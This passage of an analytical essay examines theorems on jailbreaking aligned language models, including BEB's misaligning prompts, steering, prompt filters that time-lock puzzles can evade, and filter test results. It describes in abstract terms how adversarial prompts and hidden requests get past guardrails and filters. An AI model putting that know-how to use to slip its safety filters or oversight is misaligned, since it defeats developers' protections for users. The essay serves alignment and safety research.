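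### How writers state the result

Wolf and colleagues encourage the stronger reading, that alignment is impossible. They label Theorem 1 "alignment impossibility" and claim in their discussion that a hostile prompt or conversation can reverse "any realistic alignment process on frozen LLMs". They do not define "realistic". Their claim follows from the theorem only if realistic alignment processes leave models that meet all its conditions, and nobody has shown that real training does this.

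Some later papers omit the theorem's conditions entirely. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of prompts that make models write far too much, reports the result as covering any behaviour with a non-zero probability. The model that ignores its prompt is a counterexample to that version, as it was to the BEB paper's first abstract. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by four of the five BEB authors, similarly says the earlier work showed that "prompt based alignment methods can always be undone".

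Su and colleagues describe BEB more carefully, as assuming that a model's output splits into a good and a bad component and showing that, under this assumption, a long enough input can jailbreak the model. Theorists have not settled the larger question. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, lists the mathematical bounds of safety guarantees among the field's frontier challenges.

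### What a trace of bad behaviour means

The BEB abstract exempts alignment that removes a behaviour altogether. Taken literally, this exemption covers almost nothing, because language models compute probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every token, and therefore every possible text, a probability above zero. Developers can discard improbable tokens when they sample, but Wolf and colleagues point out that this does not help once a prompt has brought the model close to P₋, because bad text is then probable.

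However, α can be zero even if every bad sentence remains possible, as in the prompt-ignoring model. The answer depends on whether training that leaves bad text possible also leaves a component with nonzero α.

The standard training objective helps to answer this. RLHF rewards good answers and penalises KL divergence from the model as it was before this stage. Su and colleagues blame the penalty for the survival of harmful answers. If r is an answer's reward and λ the weight of the penalty, the best possible model under this objective satisfies

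P_new(answer | prompt) ∝ P_old(answer | prompt) · e^(r/λ)

The exponential is never zero, so training cannot eliminate any answer that the old model could give. But if harmless answers always earn 10λ more reward than harmful ones, training divides the odds of a harmful answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for every prompt.

The effect depends on how badly the old model could behave. If prompts could bring its probability of a harmful answer arbitrarily close to 1, its odds had no upper limit, and a longer prompt can make up for the division. With β = 5 and a component that is always bad, two more sentences are enough. If no prompt could take the old model past 99%, its odds never exceeded 99 to 1. In that case, the trained model's probability of a harmful answer never exceeds about 0.45%, and no prompt can misalign it.

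A trace of bad behaviour therefore does not by itself make alignment impossible. However, the example assumes that the reward is correct after every prompt, including prompts unlike any in training, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training does not guarantee either condition.

Su and colleagues prove a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They cite BEB but use their own framework, which assumes that harmful answers remain possible after alignment and that an attacker can shift the model's output distribution by up to a fixed distance. A successful jailbreak prompt is more likely to exist when that distance is larger and when harmful answers outnumber safe ones.

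Their definition of a jailbreak is also easier to meet than BEB's definition of misalignment. A prompt succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold p, because an attacker can then expect a harmful answer after about 1/p attempts. With p at 1%, a model that refuses 99 times out of 100 counts as jailbroken, although its behaviour score would be +0.98.

Su and colleagues then used their analysis to improve the training. For harmful prompts, they changed the penalty so that it keeps the new model close to the old model's answers to a safer version of the prompt. This lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 36.95% on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on a second benchmark, AdvBench. A general measure of helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10.

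The improved model still complied with 23.5% of the HarmBench requests without any attack. It is too weakly aligned for the experiment to show much about the limits of training, but the experiment does show that training can make jailbreaks rarer even if, as the theorem implies, it cannot eliminate them.

### Limits on prompt length

Wolf and colleagues offer one "silver lining", which is that the better aligned a model is, the longer the prompt needed to reverse its alignment, so limiting prompt length might help. But their formula gives only upper bounds on the length needed, and these are too small to be useful as limits. With the paper's measured ranges for α and β, and ε = 0.01, the formula gives lengths of two to eight sentences.

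Better training would hardly change this. To raise the guaranteed length to 1,000 sentences with β = 5, a developer would have to reduce α to about 10⁻²¹⁶⁹. A length limit could protect a model if the evidence any one sentence can provide for P₋ were also limited, but Theorem 1 doesn't assume that it is.

### Control while the model runs

The follow-up paper studies activation steering, which Wolf and colleagues suggest as a remedy for the weakness that BEB describes. A developer computes vectors in much the same way as persona vectors and adds them to the model's internal activity. For a behaviour on which every answer scores −1 or +1, Wolf and colleagues prove that

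B_steered ≥ tanh(κr + artanh B₀)

Here B₀ is the unsteered model's score after a prompt, r is the strength of the steering, and κ measures how well the vectors separate good answers from bad ones. (The paper writes κ as a product of two other constants.) Each unit of steering strength multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least e^(2κ).

Steering also disturbs abilities unrelated to the target behaviour. A second theorem treats this disturbance as random noise and puts an upper bound on helpfulness, defined as the probability of a correct answer. For weak steering, the bound falls with the square of the steering strength r, while alignment rises roughly in proportion to r. The paper concludes that a little steering improves alignment more than it reduces helpfulness.

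The case for weak steering depends on the experiments as well as the two theorems, because an upper bound on helpfulness limits how helpful the steered model can be but does not prevent it from being much less helpful. In Llama 2 13B models, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the average score from negative to positive for the behaviours tested, with a fairly small loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The same technique also made an RLHF-trained model more harmful and more racist, so it protects users only if the developer controls the vectors.

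Wolf and colleagues contrast these results with BEB, arguing that strong enough steering produces an aligned response to any attack, which they consider impossible to guarantee without altering the model as it runs. But the two theorems differ in who chooses last. In BEB, the attacker chooses a prompt after the developer has fixed the model, whereas in the steering theorem the developer chooses the steering strength after the prompt is set.

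A developer who has to choose the steering strength before seeing the prompt loses most of the advantage. A model with the same vectors always added is still a fixed probability distribution over texts, so Theorem 1 applies to it if it contains a persistent bad component. With α = 10⁻⁸, β = 5 and κ = 1, and with one component always bad and the other always good, the steering theorem guarantees even odds on a good answer after a ten-sentence prompt only at a strength of about 16. Each further sentence raises the required strength by 2.5. Wolf and colleagues estimate that helpfulness already falls sharply at strengths between 1 and 10.

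The guarantee also requires the vectors to separate good answers from bad ones after the attacker's prompt. The main experiments used plain harmful instructions and racist statements, a much easier test than the BEB paper's long misaligning prompts.

### Ordinary use and a filter within BEB

Theorem 1 concerns the worst-case prompt, which most users do not send. If ordinary conversation resembles text drawn from P₊, the likelihood ratio P₋(x)/P₊(x) has an average of at most 1 over such text. Ordinary conversation of any length therefore does not raise the average odds on the bad component.

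Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives a stronger result. The chance that a text from P₊ multiplies the odds by k or more is at most 1/k. With α = 10⁻⁸, ordinary text therefore has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of raising the odds on P₋ to one in ten. A model can meet every condition of Theorem 1 and still behave well for practically everyone who is not attacking it. Rare failures would still occur at a large enough scale, since about ten out of a billion conversations would start in the bad component.

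The same inequality yields a filter that could compute each prompt's likelihood ratio and block those above ten million. A prompt has to multiply the odds on P₋ by roughly a hundred million to misalign this model, so any prompt that got through would leave the share of P₋ below 10%. The filter would wrongly block at most one in ten million texts typical of P₊. If P₊ itself behaves well, no prompt could misalign the filtered system. Reducing α would improve the filter, because the developer could raise the threshold and wrongly block fewer prompts.

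BEB thus provides no argument against filters, and the evidence that makes a prompt dangerous also makes it detectable. This particular filter would be hard to build, though, because nobody can isolate P₋ and P₊ in a real model, and because novelists, historians and content moderators have good reasons to send text that resembles P₋.

Theorem 4, on best-of-n sampling, has a similar gap. It assumes a perfect judge of behaviour, and the attack works only because the system must return one of the model's n answers. If the developer adds a fixed refusal to the candidates, a perfect judge can always choose it. The real difficulty is recognising harmful text, which other impossibility results address directly.

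### Theorems about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do not cite BEB, but they use cryptography to prove limits on prompt filters that have much less computing time than the model they protect. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough time can read a request hidden in such a puzzle, while to the faster filter the puzzle looks random. If these puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model with a corresponding source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

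A second theorem covers filters that read the model's output, including those that run longer than the model. Its proof uses a specially constructed model and a specially constructed standard of harm.

BEB applies to every model that meets its conditions, whereas these theorems show that at least one troublesome model exists. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, citing the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason not to rely on filters for a model nobody can inspect. But it does not support their broader conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety, because a filter that fails for some possible model may still work for the one a developer has trained.

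*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Its main theorem assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. If a rewriting rule is continuous, meaning that it treats similar prompts similarly, and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, then it cannot make every output safe. Such a rule leaves prompts just below the safety threshold unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave some prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged. A computer has checked the proofs.

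However, a prompt exactly at the threshold may be harmless. Suppose prompts have harm scores from 0 to 1 and real harm begins at 0.5. A developer can rewrite every prompt that scores above 0.4 into one that scores 0.4. This rule is continuous and prevents all harm, though it also alters some harmless prompts that score between 0.4 and 0.5. A further theorem proves that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold, but only if harm rises steeply compared with the defence's power to reduce it.

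Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorems do not rule out safety training, changes to the model, hard blocklists, output filters or human review. They compare their work with four earlier theorems, but not with BEB. Their trilemma is compatible with BEB and does not overlap with it, because the trilemma concerns one way of changing text before the model receives it, while BEB concerns what the model does with the text it receives.

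### The unlimited supply of prompts

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the broadest claim. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that some harmful prompts will evade any finite set of guardrails, because the supply of prompts is infinite. The argument uses none of BEB's assumptions and instead adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed system of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable.

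The proof does not establish this conclusion. Its unprovable statement is that no computer program below a certain length can print a given prompt. That concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. The prompt also belongs, by definition, to the set that the policy blocks. No prompt evades a policy that blocks everything, though such a policy is useless, so the claim cannot hold for every policy.

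Vassilev also gives a version for models that read a limited amount of text. He correctly observes that current limits are so large that no organisation could test every prompt that fits, but a simple rule can still cover more prompts than anyone could list. His practical advice, to keep searching for new harmful prompts and updating the guardrails, does not depend on the theorem.

### How filters perform in tests

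Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine a theorem with measurements. They cite Su and colleagues and Ball and colleagues, but not BEB. Like Su and colleagues, they assume that alignment makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them. They add filters to existing models and vary how many times each filter may query the model. The table shows the share of answers labelled harmful when they used their simplest filter, which samples several answers and returns the one that looks least risky.

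| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret the flattening as a "harm floor" that more filtering will not remove. They also ran a smaller test that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and labelled some answers from every model as harmful. However, they "do not claim that alignment is impossible".

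The evidence for a floor is weak. The rates were still falling between 16 and 64 queries, and the theorem's positive minimum for each number of queries could shrink towards zero as that number grows. The filter in the table also has to return one of the model's own answers. If half of the answers to a prompt were harmful, 64 independent samples would all be harmful less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts, so a filter that could detect harm would almost never fail on that prompt. The remaining failures must come mainly from prompts that almost always produce answers labelled harmful, or from cases where the filter can't tell which answers are harmful. The researchers used keywords both to estimate risk in the filter and to label the results, so crude scoring may explain the apparent floor as much as any limit on alignment does.
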